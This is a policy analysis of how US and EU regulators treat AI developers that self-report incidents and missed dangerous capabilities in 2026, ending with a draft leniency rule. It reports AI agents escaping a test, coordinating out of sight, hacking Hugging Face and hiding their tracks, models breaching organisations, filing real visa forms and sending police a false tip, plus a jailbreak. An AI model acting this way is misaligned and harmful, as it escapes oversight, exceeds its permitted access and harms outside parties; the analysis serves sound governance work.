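Developers that disclosed incidents in 2026 faced public criticism and a demand for faster reports, but no regulator seems to have fined any of them over what they disclosed. Most of these incidents happened in testing, when a model did something nobody had told it to do, such as breaking into another company's computers. None was a missed capability in the strict sense, but they provide some early evidence of how officials treat an AI company that reports bad news. No American authority had promised the companies leniency beforehand.

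### Why an incident isn't a missed capability

On 16 October the US standards body NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary advice for companies that train and test AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision). According to the National Law Review, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or the human oversight its operator imposed. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable risk of it.

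A missed capability fits neither definition, because a model can have a dangerous ability for a year without any event taking place. An agent can also cause a control incident using only skills that its developer knew about.

But an incident can expose a missed capability. Suppose a developer's tests put a model below its threshold for cyberattacks, and the model later escapes a test environment and breaks into three companies. The developer would naturally report a faulty test environment, but the break-ins would also be evidence that the below-threshold finding was wrong, and the developer ought to repeat its cyber tests. The ten practices the National Law Review summarises include checking whether similar agents were involved and replaying the incident against the new controls, but not revisiting the model's capability tests.

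OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the closest case in 2026 to a developer raising a model's risk classification after more work. Within a month, the company went from not ruling out the Critical level for cybersecurity to classifying the model as Critical. OpenAI hadn't released Astra yet, so it had sold nothing based on a mistaken result and had no violation to report.

### What the companies disclosed

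In the most serious case, the victim came forward before the developer did. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. According to OpenAI's August incident report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack and tried to cover their tracks, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

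OpenAI's report would probably have come too late for a discount like EPA's, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

Anthropic did better, disclosing on 30 July, ten days after OpenAI's discovery, that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that a malicious software package made by one model, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. The timing suggests that OpenAI's embarrassing disclosure prompted Anthropic to look back through its own tests, even without an offer of leniency.

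In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported. In October, Anthropic published an account of several unintended actions by its models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia.

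| What happened | When | Who disclosed it first | Longest gap between event and disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July | 5 days, and 9 until OpenAI traced the attack to its agents |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | Anthropic, on 30 July | Up to 4 months |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications | May and August | Anthropic, in October | About 5 months |
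| An Anthropic model sent police a false tip | July | Anthropic, in early October | 2 to 3 months |

The outsider was by far the quickest, though an attack on your own computers is easier to notice than one stray form among thousands of test runs. Other cases followed the same pattern. AI firms often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to a Reuters report carried by the Singapore news outlet CNA on 12 November.

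Anthropic probably could have kept quiet about the visa forms. The applications were incomplete and had gone nowhere, so outside discovery seems unlikely, and a company thinking only about fines would have had little reason to disclose them. Anthropic may have wanted to be honest or to protect its reputation for honesty. It was also about to sell shares to the public, and it filed the paperwork in late October. A company in that position takes a large risk if it hides a known problem from investors.

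### Which date counts?

The Philadelphia police criticised what they described as a roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip. Anthropic's model sent the tip in July, and Anthropic noticed it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay therefore came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip.

EPA would probably have started its 21-day clock in late September, so Anthropic would have met that deadline. Anthropic would probably have missed the 24-hour deadline that the FAA ordinarily set for airlines. Pilots have ten days to report, and that period can start when they *should* have known. Under that rule, the dispute would be over whether Anthropic should have checked its logs in July.

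This matters even more for a missed capability, because the problem is the gap between the original test and the discovery. A developer that honestly misses an ability in January and finds it with a new method in December has an eleven-month gap, even if it reports the day after the discovery. Counting from January would leave that developer worse off than one that stopped looking, while counting only from the discovery would mean that a developer that never checks its old results is never late. The American agencies have started to collect reports without settling which date counts.

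### The task force's demand

On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide probe covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Disclosures about the incident are therefore unlikely to have prompted the probe, though information that a company volunteered could still become part of the investigation.

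President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, at the end of September. Its leaders responded to Anthropic's October account with a general warning that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that they told the companies they would not tolerate late notice, poor repairs or "a failure to take responsibility". The leaders didn't specify a deadline in days or a penalty.

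On 15 October the task force held its first official meeting and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for its work that ends around 12 February 2027. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Emil Michael, a senior defence official and vice chair of the task force, took charge of designing a system for labs to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules.

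A developer that missed a capability would have to report it under "other problems". The science advisers' list includes biosecurity, so the task force clearly cares about dangerous knowledge, but the reporting system seems to have started as a response to agents misbehaving on the internet.

The task force also had to work out who would read the reports. In early October, Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, the civilian cyber agency, was missing from the project, but by 16 October it was a co-author of the new practices. The agencies asked companies to first meet their existing legal duties to report cyber incidents, then volunteer information about control incidents and near-misses to offices at NIST and the National Security Agency.

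In October the agencies asked companies to keep model weights, logs, reasoning traces and even the actions that their controls blocked, and to write a report afterwards, but offered nothing in return. These records would also help a regulator judge a missed capability. But Hoefer observes that a report explaining what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, is also very useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. The National Law Review notes that the agencies didn't address legal privilege, and it expects the voluntary practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. A developer that follows them therefore produces evidence against itself, but may look careless if it doesn't.

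### Whom would the November relief cover?

On 12 November the task force met again and discussed relief from liability. Journalists gave three different accounts of who would get it.

Officials discussed ways to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks, energy companies and emergency services, to disclose weaknesses and attacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to an administration statement reported by Reuters and carried by CNA. The statement mentions AI developers separately, in a part where Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. By this account, nobody offered the developers any relief.

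Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes wider relief. He reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies that suffer cyberattacks because AI overwhelmed their defences. The official wording he quotes refers to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place" and doesn't mention critical infrastructure or AI developers.

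Bloomberg's account, which Shorouk News carried in Arabic as *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, cites an unnamed official. The official said that agencies' old standards for punishing companies after a cyber incident might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information. The task force therefore urged agencies to limit liability for serious security incidents for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer, to encourage AI companies to report them.

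The accounts may describe the same proposal from different sides, since an AI company can also be the victim of a cyberattack. They differ when the AI company's own model is the attacker.

| Who wants relief | Reuters, via CNA | Geller | Bloomberg, via Shorouk News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bank that AI agents hacked | Yes | Yes, if its defences had been reasonable | Possibly |
| Hugging Face, the victim in July | Probably not | Yes, if its defences had been reasonable | Probably |
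| OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face | No | No | Apparently |
| Model M's developer | No | No | No |

The official wording deserves more weight than an anonymous briefing, and it suggests that the protection is meant for victims. On that reading, the task force proposed to protect companies like Hugging Face, while companies in OpenAI's position would be no more protected than they were in October. The last row is the same throughout because Model M's missed biology ability isn't a cyberattack, whoever reports it.

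None of this is binding yet, because the task force is advisory and can only encourage regulators. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) notes that the administration didn't explain which sectors would have to report or whether reporting would be voluntary. The FTC is the obvious agency to ask for restraint, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force. In the same weeks, the FTC was preparing possible legal action against AI companies over the safety of their products. It is unclear from the three accounts whether the proposed limit would affect that investigation.

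### A law about to lapse

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gave American companies some legal protection when they voluntarily shared information about cyber threats with one another and with the government. It also covers defensive monitoring of networks that might otherwise break wiretapping laws. Congress temporarily extended the act in September, and it was due to lapse in early December unless Congress acted again. According to Infobae, the administration left it unclear whether the relief it discussed in November would replace the act or add to it.

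Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, warned that without the act, lawyers would get a veto over what companies share. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, had made a similar argument in July about Gold Eagle, an initiative for government and industry to pool information about software flaws. FDD (2026) expected companies to hesitate if sharing exposed them to lawsuits, antitrust trouble or reputational damage. Gold Eagle also asks companies for information about how their models behave, which is closer to disclosing a missed capability than anything else in this field.

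Even if Congress renews the act, it would help developers only in limited cases. A lab that finds its model can break into well-protected networks could argue that this is information about a cyber threat, but it couldn't make that argument about dangerous virology capabilities.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, objects in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* to a Senate proposal that would shield large technology firms just as AI makes threats to data security worse. Its objection also has some force against the November idea, because companies have less reason to strengthen their defences in a year when regulators don't punish weak ones. Limiting the relief to organisations with reasonable protections partly answers this, provided that someone checks those protections.

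### The accord meeting of 3 December

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's models, signed a voluntary accord with the White House that relies on outside audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a self-regulatory framework. The task force met the signatories on 3 December to set dates.

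According to CNA, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models. Each also agreed to announce by that date a process for preventing its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

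CNA lists no date for incident reporting or for relief from liability. The auditors might still matter more than either measure. The Model M calculation showed that a developer has little reason to re-test unless outsiders are likely to find the missed capability, and auditors working inside the company have unusually good access for outsiders. The auditors' importance depends on whether they may tell the government what they find, and on whether they examine capability tests or only how well the company contains its agents. The published commitments emphasize containment more.

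The White House also repeated its view that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Although the results sounded dangerous, this public response was much calmer than the one in October. It would be more encouraging if it were clear how the government learned of the discoveries.

### Did volunteers draw more scrutiny?

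Arnold and Llerena predicted that companies that volunteer information would attract more scrutiny than those that don't, and the events of 2026 partly support this. Anthropic reported the visa applications itself, and its model became the task force's first case. The company also received the criticism from Philadelphia. Nobody similarly singled out a company that had disclosed nothing.

The formal consequences, by contrast, fell mostly on the whole industry. The FTC's probe covers several labs, the task force addressed its October warning to all of them, and every signatory of the accord got the same dates in December. A developer that volunteered information got bad press, but competitors that disclosed less ended up with the same new obligations. Commercially, that is better for the discloser than being singled out for a penalty.

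The harshest action against a single developer followed a discovery by outsiders. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that stopped all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to an official cited in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the problem.

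The ban lasted several weeks. Afterwards Fable 5 became widely available, but Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to American organisations that the government had approved, according to Newsday. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly $20 billion a year earlier in 2026. At that rate, losing 1% of sales for three weeks would cost about $11.5 million, more than ten times the largest fine under California's SB 53.

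One could conclude that developers fare far worse when outsiders discover a problem than when they report it themselves, which is the difference a leniency programme tries to create. But Ben Murphy, a scholar at the Institute for Progress, drew nearly the opposite lesson. Fortune (2026) reports his view that labs might now be less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government, because Anthropic's openness seemed to have backfired. Anthropic was also already in a dispute with the administration, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk for Pentagon contractors, so another company with the same jailbreak might have been treated less harshly in June.

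A more basic problem with the comparison to silent firms is that, as in the studies of polluters, nobody knows how many incidents they had. A silent firm may have avoided scrutiny because it had no incidents, or because it had several and told nobody, in which case it won't appear in any list of cases.

The disclosures also varied in seriousness. The visa forms and the false tip did little harm, but the three breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July were serious. Nobody seems to have forced Anthropic to disclose them, though the press was already covering OpenAI's agents heavily, which made it a favorable time to disclose something similar.

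### Report now, or wait for the offer?

In October 2026 the task force threatened developers who report late, and within about five weeks, in November, it discussed protecting at least some of those who come forward. Shorouk News describes this as a shift from threats to incentives. Announcing an incentive before it exists can give developers with bad results a reason to delay reporting until it takes effect.

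Suppose, using invented figures, that a company expects a penalty of $10 million if it reports an incident today and $20 million if outsiders expose it. It sees a 40% chance that regulators will adopt a full waiver within two months, and a 10% chance each month that somebody finds the incident first. If the company waits two months, it expects to pay 0.19 × $20 million for the risk of exposure and 0.81 × 0.6 × $10 million for the case where no waiver arrives. The total is about $8.7 million, so waiting is cheaper. At a 20% monthly chance of exposure, waiting costs about $11 million, so reporting today is cheaper.

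A vague promise of leniency can delay the reports it was meant to encourage, especially where outsiders rarely find anything. A waiver that also covered companies that had already reported would remove the reason to wait. A firm end to the 12-month period would push companies to report sooner, as the deadline did in EPA's 1991 chemical programme, but the possibility of an extension weakens that pressure.

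Model M's developer would gain nothing by waiting. The relief wouldn't cover its problem under any of the three accounts, because the problem isn't a cyber incident. The European Commission, which can impose the largest fine the developer faces, isn't part of the offer. While the developer waits, the model stays on sale without its safeguards, and more time passes since the engineer wrote the note.

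## What would a good leniency rule for AI developers say?

A good rule would cut the fine for a developer that promptly reports a missed capability, take back what the developer saved in the meantime, and keep every duty that comes with the model's true capabilities. The main published proposals don't go that far. They protect outside testers or mention leniency for developers in a sentence or two, and the most detailed federal bill gives developers no credit for self-reporting.

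### What people have proposed

A safe harbor is a legal promise not to punish people who meet stated conditions. The most carefully worked-out one for AI safety is meant for auditors and researchers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent experts with access to confidential information to check developers' safety claims. They worry that auditors will turn down the riskiest systems, since a lawsuit from an unhappy developer could cost far more than the audit fee. Researchers who work without a contract have a similar problem, because terms of service meant to prevent misuse can also deter honest safety tests.

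The safe harbor would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account suspensions. In return, they would have to test under disclosed rules, report their findings responsibly, leave sensitive data alone and break no other law. Testers might have to prove afterwards that they met these conditions, so the protection would not be blanket immunity. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable for a harm that the audit covered.

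This would help a leniency programme indirectly, because developers have more reason to re-test when outsiders are free to look, but it offers nothing to a developer that finds its own mistake. Brundage and colleagues are wary of liability shields for developers. They think the case for one is strongest when users knowingly misuse a model in ways that best practice could not have prevented, and a careless miss is nearly the opposite. They warn that a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit would give companies "something for nothing".

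Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, come closer to leniency for developers. They observe that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind, so they had reason to know this problem firsthand. They propose protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, as some environmental and financial rules do. They don't set conditions for this protection or say whether it would cover lawsuits by victims.

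A leniency rule could also let regulators punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. Developers could pay a deposit when they join the scheme and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith. The scheme could share safety information only with developers that contribute it. That information could be valuable to a developer that doesn't know its test harness understates what its models can do.

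In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied incident reporting in nine American industries and found that voluntary schemes often give reporters limited protection from liability. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. But protection doesn't guarantee that companies will join. When the rail regulator copied NASA's aviation system, only 23 of about 800 railroads took part. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI, partly because developers compete fiercely.

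They also distinguish between an *issue*, which is a hazardous condition of a system, and an *incident*, which is an event that did or could have caused harm. A missed capability is an issue, so a reporting system built only for incidents will not cover it.

### The FRONTIER Act and its critics' worries

The most detailed federal text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it knew enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. An earlier proposal known as GAAIA would have allowed 15 days, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum commentary. The bill is broader than California's SB 53 because three of its four kinds of incident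 require no actual harm. But discovering that a model has had a dangerous ability all along would not count as a reportable incident.

The bill's fines are much larger than California's. A developer that breaks the transparency and reporting duties, which include following its own safety framework, would owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. Model M's developer would owe up to about $183 million for a six-month breach. In the earlier arithmetic, which assumed a 20% chance of outside discovery, a full waiver made re-testing worthwhile only if the fine exceeded 170 million euros. The bill's six-month maximum is roughly that large, but the bill has no waiver or discount for developers that report themselves. It does excuse inaccurate statements made reasonably and in good faith, which helps a developer that made an honest miss but not a careless one.

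The FRONTIER Act does give something like leniency to auditors. The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending across three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier. If new information led the verifier to conclude that an earlier finding of adequate safeguards no longer held, it would have to tell the government within seven days. A verifier could lose its licence if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, but not if it had reported the problem and recommended a good fix that the developer ignored. Model M's developer, with a turnover of 2 billion euros a year, would probably meet the revenue test but not the spending test, so it wouldn't need a verifier.

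The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the bill's limits on state law target statutes such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would then have few duties of their own to enforce, so a penalty discount for self-reporting would have to come from Congress or federal enforcement policy.

Others put more emphasis on keeping developers liable. In its June framework for advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) argues that complying with a federal regime should not by itself give a developer immunity or a safe harbor under state law. Quartz (2026) reports that the company also wants civil penalties that depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of another proposed framework, uses liability for severe harms as its backstop, with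 no blanket safe harbor. Reducing the regulatory fine for developers who self-report is compatible with these positions as long as victims can still sue.

### A draft rule

The draft below borrows from the older programmes wherever their conditions suit AI. The numbers are judgements, and a regulator could reasonably choose others.

| Clause | What the rule would require | Closest precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
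| Missed capability | The saved version of the model that the developer first tested shows the ability under a better test | The EU Code's duty to update an inaccurate assessment |
| First test | A test that met the minimum standard means no punitive fine, and a weaker test leaves a quarter of it | EPA's 100% and 75% discounts |
| Deadline | A provisional notice within 21 days of reasonable grounds for doubt, and results within 30 days of the notice | EPA's deadline and the cartel marker |
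| Outside discovery | The notice comes before the developer knows, or should know, that an outsider has found the ability | EPA and the Justice Department |
| Interim safeguards | Cheap restrictions from the notice, and full safeguards or withdrawal after a positive result | The FAA's company programme |
| Savings | The developer repays what it saved on safeguards, at a published monthly rate | EPA's economic benefit component |
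| Repeat misses | No discount for a second miss with the same cause within five years | EPA's bar on repeat violations |
| Serious harm | No discount if someone has already used the ability to cause it | EPA's exclusion for actual harm |
| Confidentiality | Publication once safeguards are in place, and after 90 days at the latest | The Justice Department's published declinations |
| Recipient | The regulator, which passes on the testing lesson without names | NASA's anonymous warnings |

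The rule waives the penalty but not the reclassification. Once a test puts Model M above the threshold, the developer must meet every duty that applies there, however quickly it reported. Those duties cost Model M's developer 30 million euros in the earlier example, so temporarily waiving them would probably bring in more reports. But the regulator wants the reports mainly so that developers add the safeguards.

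### Which discoveries count?

A vague definition of "missed capability" would let developers argue that what they found doesn't count as one. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that responded to safety investigations by denying that defects existed or were related to safety. One later recalled vehicles over the same problem. Some states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that ended this exemption for cases where the key was stolen saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches.

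The draft therefore requires the developer to keep the exact version it tested, so that a regulator can check whether the ability was already there. If that version shows the ability under the new method, the earlier tests missed it. If only a later version shows it, the model gained the ability through an update, and the ordinary rules for updates apply. An ability that appears only with a better harness still counts as missed, because attackers can use better harnesses too.

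Leniency should also be available to a developer that can no longer rule out the capability, as was the case for OpenAI with Astra in August. Otherwise a developer would have to wait for proof before it could claim leniency.

### How good must the first test have been?

A strict minimum standard would reserve leniency for careful developers, who deserve it most but in Europe probably face no fine anyway. The developers with something to confess are those whose first tests were weak, and excluding them would discourage them from reporting. The draft therefore gives them a smaller discount, as the EPA does for violations found by chance.

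For a biology test, the standard might require a version of the model that doesn't refuse, tools at least as good as those the developer's customers have, and about 150 attempts, which would probably catch an ability that works one time in fifty. The developer would also need to keep records. For biology tests, Kolt and colleagues suggest reporting who ran them, the testers' skills, and the software and fine-tuning they used.

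A fixed testing standard goes out of date quickly, but a vague one leaves developers unsure whether they qualify for leniency. The FRONTIER Act would have a new Commerce Department official write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them at least once a year, and a testing standard could follow the same schedule. The regulator should judge a test by the standard in force when the developer ran it, so that later improvements in testing don't cause honest misses to be treated as careless.

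### When does the deadline start?

Starting the deadline when a developer confirms a capability is simple, and regulators receive fewer false alarms. But the developer controls when it confirms anything. Model M's managers could leave the engineer's note unanswered for a year and still meet the deadline by reporting the day after the test. Starting the deadline at suspicion prevents this, but it leads to arguments about what counts as suspicion.

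Settling the triggers in advance could reduce those arguments. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings list the assumptions they depend on and lapse when those assumptions fail. A below-threshold finding could work the same way. The finding for Model M might include the assumption that the model cannot complete long laboratory-planning problems. When the engineer sees it complete one, the finding lapses and the 21 days begin, whatever her managers believe about the dangerous part. A regulator would need to approve the list, because developers would otherwise choose assumptions that would almost never fail.

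The provisional notice makes the early deadline easier to meet. Wei and Heim suggest a similar approach for severe incidents, in which a company would report soon after discovery and add details as it investigated. If Model M's biology tests came back clean, the developer would withdraw the notice. The regulator would promise not to use withdrawn notices to open investigations, though it could still check that the tests were real.

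### What if an outsider finds it first?

A strict version of EPA's and the Justice Department's rules on outside discovery would punish a developer that re-tested in good faith while an evaluator it didn't know about was doing the same. Under the draft, the test is instead whether the developer knew or should have known about the outside testing, and the developer has the burden of proof.

Evaluators often tell companies in advance what they are about to publish. They might stop if developers could still claim the discount after being warned, so under the draft, the chance to claim it ends when the warning arrives. To encourage quick action, the regulator could still take a quarter off the punitive fine if the developer adds safeguards within two days.

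Unlike EPA's policy, the draft doesn't require the developer to have found the ability voluntarily, so a scheduled test can earn the discount. Findings by the developer's own auditors are harder to classify. Always treating them as outside discovery would give the developer a reason to show the auditors less, but never doing so would let it wait for the auditors to find the problem and then claim the credit. A reasonable compromise is to treat an auditor's finding as the developer's own only if the developer supplied the evidence or asked for the test.

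### Safeguards and savings

Southwest kept flying planes it hadn't inspected after its disclosure in 2007, so a rule for AI needs a firm requirement to act. But requiring full safeguards from the first suspicion would be a mistake. In the Model M example, the stricter duties cost about 3.3 million euros a month and nine suspicions in ten are false, so two months of testing would waste about 6 million on average. That would bring the average cost of re-testing to 10 million, even with a full waiver. The developer would expect to lose less, 9 million, by ignoring the suspicion, even if outsiders were certain to find the ability.

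The draft therefore requires only light restrictions at first, such as stronger filters on biology questions and limits on new access, and allows 30 days for the test. If the result is positive, the developer must apply full safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that has published its model's weights can't withdraw them, but it can stop distributing them and warn the government.

Acting early might also protect the developer from a forced shutdown. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, and would have to lift the order once the risk had passed. A developer that reports with safeguards already in place has a good argument that no order is needed.

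Having to repay savings makes a late report more expensive, so the draft lets careful developers repay less. If a developer's first test met the standard, it repays only what it saved from the day it had reasonable grounds for doubt. Otherwise, it repays what it saved since release. A fixed monthly rate would let developers calculate what they owe in advance, as chemical companies could in 1991.

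### Repeat misses and serious harm

Banning a second discount would give a careful developer a reason to hide its second honest miss. But a developer that kept testing a version of its model that refuses requests, after promising to stop, would be acting as Southwest did. So the draft bars the discount only when the new miss has the same cause as an earlier one. This fits Anthropic's idea of penalties that rise with repetition, provided the regulator counts repeated mistakes and not merely repeated discoveries.

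The draft denies the discount only when harm has already happened. It leaves out EPA's exclusion for possible danger, which would disqualify most of the reports an AI regulator wants. A developer that learns of actual harm will usually have to report it under the incident rules anyway, so denying the discount in those cases loses little.

### Who should read the report?

Wei and Heim note that reporting systems seldom both teach an industry lessons and hold companies to account, because the two aims call for opposite designs. A neutral recipient like NASA would make engineers more willing to report, but it couldn't order safeguards. The developer should report to the regulator, which would then share the testing lesson with other developers and a body such as AISI without naming the model. Kolt and colleagues similarly suggest giving names to trusted government recipients and sending others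 anonymous reports where possible.

The promise of leniency must also bind everyone who can seek or impose a fine. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department receives the reports, but the Attorney General and participating state attorneys general can sue for penalties, so a letter from Commerce alone would do little to reassure a cautious lawyer. This is simpler in Europe, where the Commission both receives the reports and imposes the fines. A developer that sells in both the United States and Europe would still need to file twice.

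A good rule would keep the report secret for at most 90 days. Publishing it at once would tell attackers which model to use before its safeguards were ready, but keeping it secret indefinitely would leave customers uninformed and might protect the company more than the public.

A developer's self-report should not be evidence in private lawsuits, but the underlying test records should remain available to courts. Protecting the records too would hurt victims, while developers would be less likely to report if neither were protected. Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that companies that fear litigation may deliberately write less down. The minimum standard partly addresses this problem, because a developer without records can't show that it met the standard.

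### Three versions of Model M

Suppose the Commission would normally fine the developer 40 million euros as punishment, plus 20 million for the money it saved on safeguards over six months. The total of 60 million is the legal maximum. The 30 million for stricter duties is added in every version.

*A scheduled re-test.* The developer's first test met the standard. Six months later, a routine re-test with a newer harness shows the ability, and the developer reports it ten days after seeing the result. It owes no punitive fine. At 3.3 million a month, it saved about 1.1 million in those ten days, and the regulator might waive that amount as trivial.

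Suppose a company's first test missed an ability because it left out tools that the company's own customers had. On 1 December an outside evaluator sends the company a draft showing the ability, to be published on 15 December. The company reports on 14 December and adds no safeguards until then. Although it is the first to tell the regulator, it pays the full 60 million because it had known about the evaluator's findings for 13 days. If it had added safeguards by 3 December, it would have paid 50 million. If it had happened to report when it did without having heard from the evaluator, it would have paid 30 million.

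Suppose the company skimped on its first test to save time, running only 20 attempts on a version of the model that often refused. On 1 December the engineer writes her note about the better harness. The company sends a provisional notice on 15 December, finds the ability in early January and adds full safeguards. It pays a quarter of the punitive fine, or 10 million, plus the 20 million it saved and a little more for the last few weeks.

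| Version | Punitive fine | Savings repaid | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled re-test, reported in ten days | €0 | About €1 million | About €1 million |
| Reported the day before an evaluator publishes | €40 million | €20 million | €60 million |
| Skimped first test, reported on time | €10 million | €20 million | €30 million |

The third result could change if the company's emails showed that managers kept the test short because they expected bad news. That would be close to a feigned miss, so the company should get no discount. The regulator would have to read those emails before promising anything final.

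The rule gives a careful developer much more reason to re-test than it gives a careless one. Under the earlier assumptions, a developer whose first test met the standard saves money by checking the note if the chance of outside discovery is above 44%. For a developer that skimped on its first test, the chance must be above 78%. Dropping the remaining quarter of the punitive fine would lower that threshold only to 67%, and skimping would then cost nothing extra. The deposit that Kolt and colleagues propose might do more. If the developer that skimped had paid 20 million in advance, and would lose it only if outsiders found the ability first, re-testing would be worthwhile when the chance of outside discovery is above 64%.

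### Objections to the rule

One objection is that any discount weakens deterrence. In the third version, the developer saved 20 million and paid 30 million, so skimping lost it money. But the draft doesn't recover the profits from an earlier release. If Model M brings in 1 billion euros a year, four days of sales are worth about 11 million. Much of that would go to costs, and some of those sales would have happened later anyway, but shortening a test by a few weeks could still easily be profitable. A discount for reporting a missed capability can't fix that incentive alone, so the testing standard should also be enforced directly, with fines for thin tests even when the model turns out to be harmless.

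Leniency may also favour large firms, which have lawyers to meet deadlines and staff to write test records. Larger companies used EPA's policy more. A 1-million-euro re-test is also a much bigger burden for a small developer, so the monthly repayment should depend on the model's revenue, and a public testing body could run re-tests for small developers at cost. Regulators may also favour a few large developers because they need their goodwill, and this subtler favouritism is harder to remove. Wei and Heim warn that a close relationship like the FAA's with airlines could raise concerns about regulatory capture in AI. Publishing each decision, with the reasons for the discount, would at least let outsiders compare how the regulator treated different companies.

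Customers might also object that they could use a dangerous model for up to 90 days without knowing. That is a drawback, but without the rule they might never find out. The current alternatives are not very open either. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A leniency rule could improve on this by giving the discount only to developers who share the saved model with a verifier and let the verifier publish its conclusions.

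### Would mandatory re-testing work better?

A law could simply require developers to re-test every six months and whenever a better method appears. Two biology re-tests a year would cost Model M's developer about 2 million euros, or 0.1% of its turnover, a modest price for not having to rely on its willingness to re-test.

The draft rule could not replace outside checks. A developer that skimped on testing and has since found the missed capability would pay 60 million to report it, including the cost of the stricter duties, and would risk 90 million by hiding it. Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of outside discovery is above two in three. An independent verifier that sees the test results and sends them to the government can bring that chance close to certainty. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to report at least every six months and let the government order extra assessments,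 but only for the largest developers.

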